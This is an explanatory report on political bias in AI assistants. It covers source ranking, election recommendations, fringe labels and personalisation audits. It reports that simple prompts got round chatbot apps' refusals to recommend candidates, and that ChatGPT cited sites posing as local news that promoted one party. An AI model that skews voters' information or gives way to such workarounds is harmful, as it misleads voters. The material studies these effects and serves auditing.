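When the evidence favours one side, an answer halfway between two activists is less accurate than one closer to the activist who is right, even if the anchors are perfectly symmetrical. The method can still be useful. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that neutrality can be a matter of degree and that an approximation is worth having. For disputes about values, which no evidence could settle, a rough midpoint may be about the best available.

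The training changed Qwen's policy choices as well as its tone. In a separate test, the researchers had models choose between policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with US politicians, whose preferences another model had simulated. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the middle but still on the Democratic side. This result is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's claim, in its summary of the work, that developers can reduce political bias without changing what a model believes.

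Because of the zeros in the reward table, an answer that describes a topic factually but never evaluates it gets no reward, however accurate it is. One of the training requests was "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", and Qwen could earn a reward only by offering a verdict on her. The verdict could be nuanced, and Phan and colleagues regard giving one as part of being helpful. Anthropic, by contrast, uses its system prompt to tell Claude to be cautious about sharing its opinions on political topics that people are still debating.

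## Which sources and candidates an assistant puts first

An assistant can favour one side without stating an opinion, through what it reads and whom it mentions first. When someone asks about a race for Congress, an assistant with web access typically turns the question into search queries, reads some of the pages they return and writes an answer that cites a few. Each step leaves something out. A query about abortion won't find a page about taxes, and a candidate whose pages the assistant never opened may get only a brief mention.

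Search engines also rank pages, but people can scroll past the first link. Someone who reads an assistant's answer usually sees only the pages the assistant cites, not the ones it found and ignored or the queries it didn't try.

States United's *AI and Elections* reports that from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI search replaced some of its written answers with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. Users could choose their own sources again, but the lists gave them no guidance and did not consistently recommend official state websites. The order of a list can also sway people by itself.

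### How the order of search results swayed undecided voters

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them probably had views on. They said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes, and then answered again. Everyone could open the same web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the opponent at the top, and a third saw a mixed order.

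The researchers concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Their measure, which they call vote manipulation power, is easy to misread:

vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

"Supporters" are the people who prefer the candidate the ranking favours. If 100 people are evenly split and ten switch to that candidate, support rises from 50 to 60, which is a shift of 20% even though only one person in ten changed sides.

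Epstein has since said in articles and interviews that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. Zweig contrasts this claim with the 20% in the original abstract in *Watching the watchers*, a critical examination of the study. In an evenly split group, a shift of 80% means that 40 people in 100 changed sides. That would still be a very large effect, but it comes from the groups that moved most, and the most extreme result among many small groups is usually partly due to chance.

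*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* also offers a way to estimate which elections a biased ranking could decide. Suppose that 90% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the shift is 20%:

largest margin that could be overturned = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8 percentage points

This assumes that every undecided voter uses the biased search engine, that nothing else pushes them the other way, and that the effect lasts until they vote. The experiments tested none of these assumptions.

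The order of candidates seems to matter most when people know little else about them. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with voters judging politicians they already knew, and the effect was smaller there than in the American experiments. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found a similar pattern in 2008, when they used California's random ordering of candidates on ballots to measure how position affects votes. In primaries, being listed first raised major-party candidates' vote share by one to three percentage points. In general elections, they found no detectable benefit for those candidates, probably because most voters could go by party labels.

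### Noticing a biased ranking

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that only 8.6% of participants in the largest American experiment recognised the bias, and that their opinions shifted even further than the others' did. This doesn't show that noticing the bias increased the shift, because people who read more of the top results had more chances both to spot the bias and to find the pages convincing.

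A better test assigns warnings at random, as Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues did in 2017. Without a warning, biased rankings shifted preferences by 39%. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated, so that both candidates had a share of the top positions. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments had no such effect, perhaps because they came before or after the task, whereas these alerts appeared on the results page. But such an alert is possible only if someone has already worked out that the ranking is biased.

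Other experiments have found the same effect in different settings, though Epstein led much of this work and results from independent teams would make it more convincing. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* changed the order of YouTube videos about two Australian politicians. The two groups that saw a biased order moved 1.6 and 2.3 points towards the favoured candidate on an 11-point scale. These shifts are proportionally larger than most openly persuasive chatbots have achieved, and it is hard to believe that voters with settled views would move that far.

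*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that the shift grew from 14.3% after one set of biased search results to 22.6% after three. This is direct evidence that small shifts add up, but only about 200 people saw a biased order, and the result does not show how much of the effect would last through weeks of ordinary life.

### From a list of results to a single answer

In 2022, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reported experiments closer to how people use AI assistants. In two of them, a biased answer box appeared above the search results. In a third, participants questioned a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Answer boxes shifted preferences by up to 38.6% and reduced the number of results people clicked. A single spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. The participants were again Americans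 judging Australian candidates. Because the answers themselves favoured a candidate, these results combine the effect of a prominent position with that of slanted text.

Xu, Dash and colleagues, who found in an experiment that an AI summary's stance influenced attitudes, also varied where the summary appeared on the results page. Summaries at the top moved attitudes on the issue more than the same summaries in the middle. Placement made no reliable difference to support for policies or to what people intended to do. Position therefore matters for AI text too, but the researchers moved the whole summary and did not change the order of sources inside it.

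Suppose an answer about a ballot measure draws on three sources, and readers give 50% of their attention to the first, 30% to the second and 20% to the third.

| Source | Original order | First and third swapped | Third source left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the measure | 50% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Neutral | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Opposes the measure | 20% | 50% | 0% |

In the original order, supporters get two and a half times as much attention as opponents, and the swap reverses this. Both versions of the answer cite the same three sources, so an auditor who only counted citations would find no difference. If the assistant drops the opposing source, the count changes, but the reader cannot tell that a third source existed.

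### Websites that posed as local news

Less than two weeks before the 2026 midterms, reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT said at the top of its answer that the Democrat Sean McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

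The Beacon was one of ten sites that presented themselves as local news outlets and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belonged to a network of 37 websites, identified by the security firm VisionHeight, that mostly promoted Democrats. All but one of the 37 were registered within eight minutes on 15 September. NPR could not establish who ran them. McCann did not respond to NPR's questions, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

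The sites suited chatbots well. They explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), which many news organisations block. Many of their articles were written as questions and answers, a format chatbots tend to cite more often.

NPR then asked several products 37 questions about the ten races. ChatGPT cited at least one page from the network in 19 of its answers, and 17 of those cited one of the imitation news sites. It often cited them alongside better sources such as Ballotpedia. Gemini cited none, though it declined to answer seven questions. Google search showed none on its first page of results.

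The reporters asked each question once and wrote the questions with these candidates in mind, so the figure of half doesn't measure how often ordinary election answers cite such sites. The comparison with Google's products is more informative because they were asked the same questions and had access to the same web. It suggests that ChatGPT could have avoided relying on these sources.

Obscure races may be the most exposed, because when a subject has little credible coverage, whoever publishes first supplies most of the answer. Researchers call such a subject a data void. When NPR asked about five city council candidates whom one of the sites had covered, ChatGPT cited that site every time.

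None of this required false statements. The network's articles linked to voting records and mainstream reporting, and McCann may really have published the most detailed plan. The network misled by presenting campaign material as the work of a local newsroom. An assistant that cites such a page next to Ballotpedia makes it look more credible. NPR examined the citations but did not test whether the answers changed readers' minds.

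### Two models that picked opposite parties

Before the 3 November midterms, Convovo, an AI research and design company led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

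Convovo queried the models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build AI into their own products, rather than through the apps most people use. It told the models to name one candidate without hedging. When the researchers put the same direct question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI replied that the test therefore did not reflect its users' experience. Parikh said that simple prompts could get round the apps' refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

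The percentages also don't measure how strongly each model leans. If it had to choose, a model that very slightly favors the Democrat in every race would pick Democrats 100% of the time, and so would a model that rates every Republican unfit for office. Party wasn't the only factor, since Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, but that adds little to the percentages. If each model always picked one of the two main parties, and they favored opposite parties 92% and 97% of the time, they could agree in only 5% to 11% of races.

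The models' searches are more useful evidence about ordinary answers. GPT looked up healthcare and abortion more often, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican. Grok was more likely to search for both. Someone who asked for a neutral comparison could get a lopsided one if the assistant searched the same way.

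The assistants also used different sources. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan reference sites. GPT often relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so commercial agreements may influence which sources an assistant uses.

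Parikh reran 30 races with web search off to find out whether the searches caused the recommendations. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning the numbers a model acquires in training, and that Grok's depends on what it finds online.

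The conclusion about GPT is well supported, because 24 out of 25 is close to the 97% it reached with search on. The conclusion about Grok is weaker, because a refusal to answer doesn't show that a model has no preference, and three choices are too few to reveal one. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If those tokens contained instructions about politics or sources, they could also have affected the result.

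Convovo's question also left out what the voter wanted. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which of eleven parties each voter should choose. They varied the voters' policy views, sex and region across 36,300 observations, so the effect of each detail on the recommendation can be seen. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, assistants tended to point left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. It attributes the way assistants handle politics partly to the fact that news organisations, which scrutinise political claims, increasingly block AI crawlers. A small party may match a voter's stated views best, so recommending it isn't necessarily slanted. But an assistant that relies mostly on parties' own material will judge them by their promises.

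### Recommendations in people's own accounts

Audits of real accounts suggest that explicit recommendations were rare before the election. CITP had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask for voting advice in the final days of the campaign, and found an outright recommendation in two of 576 answers. The answers varied somewhat with the user, mainly in what they emphasised. But a persistent user could get a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude about strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. After she sharpened her questions, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

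The same team repeated its audit with 167 users about a week after the vote. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that when users gave a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%). Most of those 34 favoured Democrats.

Its sources changed even more. Before the election, 78% of answers to these questions cited Democracy Works, the voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. The audit shows that an operator can replace the main source behind an assistant's answers within days, and that a user who asks only once would not know. It is less clear whether removing a neutral source exposed a preference the model already had, because the researchers had also changed the questions to the past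 tense, and OpenAI may have relaxed other restrictions once the polls had closed.

Chatbot apps behave differently from their APIs, but not always by enough to dismiss an API test. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that tested chatbots on voters' questions, told NPR that it had found Claude's answers comparable through the API and the web interface. The difference is clear for voting recommendations because of the apps' refusals, but whether there is one in the choice of search terms and sources should be checked.

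### When a source deserves to come first

Ranking some sources above others can be fair. The Associated Press employs reporters and publishes corrections, while Turning Point Action exists to win elections, and an assistant that gave both equal space would create false balance. If one side's websites contain more errors in a given year, an assistant that ranks sources well will cite that side less often. Developers can reasonably say that some of what critics call slant is quality control.

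This defence works only if the developer applies the same standard to both sides, which an audit can test. In an invented example, side A has 80 reliable pages and 20 unreliable ones, while side B has 40 reliable and 60 unreliable. An assistant cites half of the reliable pages and a tenth of the unreliable ones from each side. It therefore cites 42 pages from side A and 26 from side B. An auditor who compared only these totals would report a bias towards side A, although the assistant applied the same standard to both. If it had cited half of A's reliable pages but only a quarter of B's, accuracy could not explain the difference between those rates.

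Deciding which pages are reliable is difficult because an auditor's own politics can affect the ratings. To reduce this bias, auditors can remove the names of outlets, parties and candidates from the pages, then have fact-checkers with different political views rate them without knowing which ones the assistant cited. Auditors can also give the assistant invented pages about fictional candidates and swap only the party labels. If the order of the candidates changes, the quality of the pages can't be the reason, because the evidence is the same.

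An audit also needs to report errors, slant and poor sourcing separately. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". The headline of Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by an expert who works with Forum AI, says the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". But only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The rest of the 90% had some other fault, such as a partisan lean or a citation to a state-controlled outlet, and the combined figure doesn't show how common each fault was.

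Accuracy shouldn't be the only measure of quality either. An article in the Kalamazoo Beacon could pass every fact-check and still be a poor source for comparing candidates, because it leaves out the opponent and doesn't disclose who paid for it. An auditor who also scored disclosure and completeness would mark it down on both, and would have to do the same to a conservative site that worked the same way.

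## Calling a position mainstream, reasonable or fringe

When an assistant describes the views in its chosen sources, its wording usually signals how seriously to take each one. The table shows four such signals in an invented answer about charging drivers to enter a city centre.

| Signal | Example | What the reader can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct label | "The debunked claim that the charge hurts shops" | Who debunked it, and how |
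| Claim of agreement | "Experts agree that the charge works" | Which experts, and whether they agree that it is worth the cost or only that traffic fell |
| Uneven attribution | "The charge cuts traffic. Opponents say it hurts shops." | Whether the evidence for the first statement is any better than the evidence for the second |
| Omission | Lists the benefits and never mentions shops | That anyone objects |

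All four can be fair. If several good studies found no harm to shops, "debunked" is accurate, and a short answer can reasonably leave the claim out. If the studies conflict, the same wording creates false consensus by making a disputed view look generally accepted. The opposite mistake is false balance, which gives a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how researchers asked a model made by Alibaba whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. It answered that "removing the death penalty promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. The answer presents a value judgement as though it were a fact, so a fact-checker would find little to correct. A Google model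 that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post reported how often six models presented only one side of a political question and how often they presented both. Researchers designed the questions, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. They appear to be the 30 questions that the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. In that study, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models and perceived nearly all of the models as left-leaning.

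The Post told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old. People then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today reports these shares for the four best-known assistants:

| Assistant (model) | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
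| Claude (Opus 4.8) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4.3) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Each model gave 30 answers, so each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. Claude and Grok therefore differ by just one left-only answer. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is far too wide to be due to chance.

An assistant can be balanced across many answers without being balanced in each one. Grok gave 12 one-sided answers on the left and 10 on the right, so across all 30 questions it leaned less than Claude did. But someone who asks Grok one question will probably get only one side, whereas most of Claude's answers contained both.

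Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College, said the tools do not on average give "a truly neutral representation of really nuanced policy debates". Hall, of Stanford, pointed out that most political questions have no answer known to be true. People have to combine the facts with their own values, he said in a comment quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*.

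The test has a serious weakness, because 30 words leave little room for a second side. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication that removed the Post's conditions one at a time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
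| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions did not mention politics, but told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The replication's author suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for a thesis, though the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

The last row depends on the author's own definition of "fringe". The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer the Post coded as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one it coded as right-leaning. This excluded a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, which most Republicans would reject too. Excluding it is sensible when measuring bias between the parties, but the rule depends only on how popular a view is, so it can't show whether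 evidence supports that view.

The replication makes it hard to accept 80% as a description of ordinary ChatGPT answers. The Post's result still has some value because people also get very short answers from voice assistants and search summaries, and the result suggests which side a model leaves out when an answer has room for only one.

Counting the sides an answer mentions also doesn't measure how it treats them. Two language models regraded the answers for overall leaning, taking account of framing, hedges and conclusions. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed. GPT-5.5 therefore often mentioned both sides but still presented one more favourably.

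### Why two sides can be wrong

Gemini gave the most two-sided answers in the Post's test. According to The Decoder, it was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory, saying that expansion could strengthen the US economy. The scoring counted this as balance, but a reader could come away thinking that conquest is a normal part of American debate, even though the United Nations Charter forbids wars of conquest and few people in either party want one.

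The case for saying plainly that some claims are false is that readers want to know whether they are true. When someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, the most useful fact is that large studies have looked for a link and not found one. An answer that gives each side a paragraph hides that fact. Journalists have made this mistake before. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002, gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming. By following a rule about fairness, the reporters made the science look far less certain than it was.

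The case against labels is that they lead readers to judge an argument before hearing it. A reader who sees "the discredited view that..." has little reason to read the evidence, and cannot tell whether the label is based on fifty studies or one newspaper column. Labels also get applied more broadly over time. "Climate denier" may begin as a term for people who reject the temperature record and end up covering someone who thinks a carbon tax is too expensive. Experts can also be collectively wrong, and an assistant trained on millions of pages that repeat their premature verdict may keep repeating it after they have changed their minds.

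Hall makes a related objection to neutrality itself. A cautious answer that gives every view its due can reinforce the status quo, he told Harrison, and that is a slant of its own. He also accepts that readers' impressions of neutrality are an unreliable guide to accuracy, because some readers may hear a plain statement of fact as bias. (He and his colleagues don't think this explains their own results, since most of their 30 topics were trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve, and even many Democrats saw a left-leaning slant.)

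Both cases are strong, but the first is strongest for claims that evidence has settled, and the second for claims that evidence has left open or could never decide. Political opponents often disagree about which claims are settled, and most topics include both kinds. A label is therefore much safer on a single claim than on a whole topic or on the people who hold a view.

### Warming, wages and compulsory voting

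| Question | False balance | False consensus | A fair label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are humans warming the climate? | "Scientists are divided over whether humans are responsible." | "Scientists agree that petrol cars must go by 2035." | "Yes. Human activity has caused essentially all the warming since the late 1800s." |
| Do minimum wages cost jobs? | "Economists are split on whether a $100 minimum wage would cost jobs." | "Economists have debunked the idea that minimum wages cost jobs." | "Economists disagree about moderate increases. Very large ones would probably cost jobs." |
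| Should voting be compulsory? | "Some people say that fining non-voters raises turnout, but others doubt it." | "Experts agree that a healthy democracy requires everyone to vote." | "This depends on how you weigh equal representation against the freedom not to vote." |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the United Nations, called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, about equal to the total warming scientists had measured. Calling the opposite view false is accurate, but not everything about the climate is this certain. The panel thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 2.5 and 4°C of warming, which is a wide range, and measurements can't determine how much people today should pay to protect people in 2100.

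Assistants may be less prone to false balance on settled scientific questions than critics fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models, varying the user's tone from neutral to strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 answers, no model shifted to false balance. On climate change, Meta's Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical.

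The results were less reassuring on vaccines, where Llama rebutted myths slightly less firmly when users voiced doubt. In five-turn conversations about the climate, it became less firm about established facts, by 0.38 points on a 0-to-3 scale, but firmer in correcting myths. Most of these measures count certain kinds of wording, and the models are much smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, so the pattern may not hold for ChatGPT or Gemini.

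Economists have argued about the minimum wage for decades. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum, with others in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later repeated the comparison with payroll records and found a loss. A 2019 study of 138 state increases found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed, but a 2022 review by Neumark and Peter Shirley found that nearly 80% of US estimates suggested job losses. When the Congressional Budget Office assessed a $15 federal minimum in 2019, its central estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million.

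An assistant could quote either half of that record alone and call it "the research". To label the debate fairly, the assistant would need to specify that economists disagree about the size of the effect at moderate levels. Saying only that "economists disagree" could suggest that nobody knows anything. Agreement on the facts wouldn't settle the policy question either. Someone could accept the estimate of 1.3 million lost jobs and still support the increase because many more workers would be paid more.

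The facts about compulsory voting are easier to settle than whether the state should make people vote. Australia introduced it in 1924, and turnout in elections to its House of Representatives rose from about 59% in 1922 to 91% in 1925. Expertise in elections doesn't qualify anyone to decide for others whether voting should be compulsory. Whether the idea is "mainstream" or "fringe" depends on the country. Compulsory voting is ordinary law in Australia and Brazil but has little political support in the United States, so an assistant that calls it fringe is describing American opinion, not the merits of the idea. "Few American politicians support it" would be accurate and would tell the reader whose opinion is being counted.

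### When the label ran ahead of the evidence

The origin of COVID-19 shows how a position can be dismissed as fringe without enough evidence. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in the same city. In February 2020 The Washington Post ran a headline saying that a US senator kept repeating a "conspiracy theory that was already debunked". The same month, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". No investigation had taken place that could have ruled out a laboratory accident. In 2021 the Post removed the terms "conspiracy theory" and "debunked", explaining that nobody had determined where the virus came from.

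Official assessments since then have never agreed:

| Date | Source | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | Joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China | A laboratory incident is "extremely unlikely" (the WHO's director-general said the same day that this needed more investigation) |
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favour natural exposure with low confidence, one favours a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three are undecided |
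| June 2023 | US intelligence agencies | The Department of Energy and the FBI favour a laboratory incident, four agencies and the Council still favour natural exposure, and the CIA and one other are undecided |
| January 2025 | CIA | A research-related origin is more likely, with low confidence |
| June 2025 | The WHO's scientific advisory group | The available evidence points towards animals, but the group can't rule out a laboratory leak without data that China has not shared |

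Part of the trouble was that one label covered several claims. US agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, so it was reasonable to call that claim false. An accidental leak of a virus collected from bats is a different claim, and the most anyone could say against it was that it was unproven. The shared label grouped many people who meant the second claim with people who believed the first.

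A label can also make a disputed position sound settled. In April 2025 the White House published a web page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19", although US intelligence agencies still disagreed and most held their views with low confidence. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, 168 virologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. A fair description in mid-2025 was therefore that most scientists who study such outbreaks thought an animal origin more likely, intelligence agencies were divided, and neither explanation had been proven.

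In 2025 the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, tested how assistants describe the origin of Covid-19 as part of a study of Chinese propaganda. When asked in English, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok presented transmission from a live animal market as the most widely accepted scientific theory but acknowledged that a laboratory leak was possible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot gave more ambiguous answers. The first three came close to a fair label, and none of them appears to have called the leak theory debunked. But the report mentions only the FBI in support of a leak, although the Department of Energy and the CIA had by then reached the same conclusion. If the assistants also mentioned only the FBI, they understated official support for the theory.

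### Training for truth and leaning left

Some people explain the left-leaning answers in tests like the Post's by saying that accurate statements happen to sound left-wing. The best-known evidence on this comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of mostly everyday and scientific facts from which they had removed what little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and the left-leaning ones got higher average scores in 11 of 12 cases (four collections of facts, each with three sizes of model).

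The results by topic don't fit the explanation that training for truth makes a model lean left because the left is more often right. In the researchers' regression, the left-leaning advantage was about three and a half times as large on labour unions, where opinions depend heavily on values, as on climate change, where accuracy ought to matter most. On taxation and the death penalty the models favoured the right-leaning statements, and on the minimum wage they showed almost no lean.

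Fulay and colleagues did not find the cause of the pattern. They tested whether the true and false statements differed in style, using a crude model that processes only short runs of words. It reproduced the pattern for only one of the four collections. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have written one side's more convincingly.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were small and a reward model is only one part of making an assistant. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a left lean is unavoidable. Grok's results count against the strong version of that claim, because a third of its answers in the Post's test contained only right-leaning arguments.

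### How labels affect readers

Nobody appears to have tested an assistant's labels alone, by giving people answers that differ only in whether they call a view "mainstream" or "fringe". The closest research is on consensus messages, such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming". A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. The messages had a medium effect on how much people thought scientists agreed (0.55, on a measure close to Cohen's d) but a much smaller effect on what people believed about the science itself (0.12). The smaller effect is about the same size as the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries on opinions.

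Those messages were true, but a false claim that experts agree would probably work much the same way, since readers rarely see the survey behind such claims.

False balance also affects readers who are given the correct figures. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of several questions. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw less difference between questions on which nearly all experts agreed and those on which experts were split. An assistant that writes "most scientists disagree" and then gives each view a paragraph may therefore undo much of the caveat's effect.

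Dismissive labels seem to have less effect than people expect. Michael Wood found in 2016 that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the closest test with an AI. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans in total, most participants talked with a model that tried to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. In one version, the model still called the theory false but was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

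This was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. Shorter replies, a single message instead of a conversation, and instructions to inform rather than persuade all worked about as well as the original. For people who already hold a view, the reasons seem to matter far more than the verdict. But Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who rated their belief below 50 out of 100, so the result doesn't apply to someone who first hears of a claim when it is labelled "debunked" and has nothing to weigh against the label.

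Whether a question looks factual may also affect how readily people agree with an AI. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with an AI more often when checking a fact than when judging an opinion. This could be because facts have right answers that people can recognise. But if people also defer more on anything that sounds factual, an assistant that writes "research shows that voting should be compulsory" would win more agreement than one that presents the same view as an opinion.

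Labelling some claims can also change how people see unlabelled ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated false headlines without one as slightly more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. If this effect holds for assistants, one that correctly marks one party's errors but passes over the other's would make the second party's errors more believable.

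## Election answers that depend on who is asking

Most audits of assistants use a blank account or a developer's interface, as in the test of candidate recommendations that IBTimes UK reported, so the model has no information about the person asking. Regular users of ChatGPT have often told it a lot about themselves. Personalisation means adjusting answers to what the assistant has stored or inferred about the user, and it could lead an assistant to describe the same Senate race differently to two neighbours. The journalism magazine CJR had noted that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the way assistants present news. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton tested how it affects election answers.

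### The Princeton audit

Between 31 October and 3 November, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own account. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption, or how tariffs had affected the country. Others asked about local election news, or asked whom to vote for given a priority such as the cost of living.

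The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT never words an answer in exactly the same way twice. If the researchers had compared one answer with memory and one without, they could not have known whether memory or chance caused the difference. Two answers without memory show how much chance alone produces:

effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

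If the first gap were 0.6 points and the second 0.5, for example, memory would account for only 0.1.

Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on. CITP Blog reports the same measures for the team's post-election follow-up audit.

| | Before the election | After the election |
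| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra difference when memory was on | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.16 standard deviations |
| Shift towards the user's own party | 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05) | 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07) |
| Average distance from neutral, all answers | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |

These are standard deviations of the answers' slant, not of readers' opinions, so they can't be compared with the effect sizes in the persuasion experiments. CITP equates 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, which is six points wide. On that basis, memory moved a Democrat's and a Republican's answers apart by less than 0.2 points. Few readers would notice that difference even with both answers in front of them.

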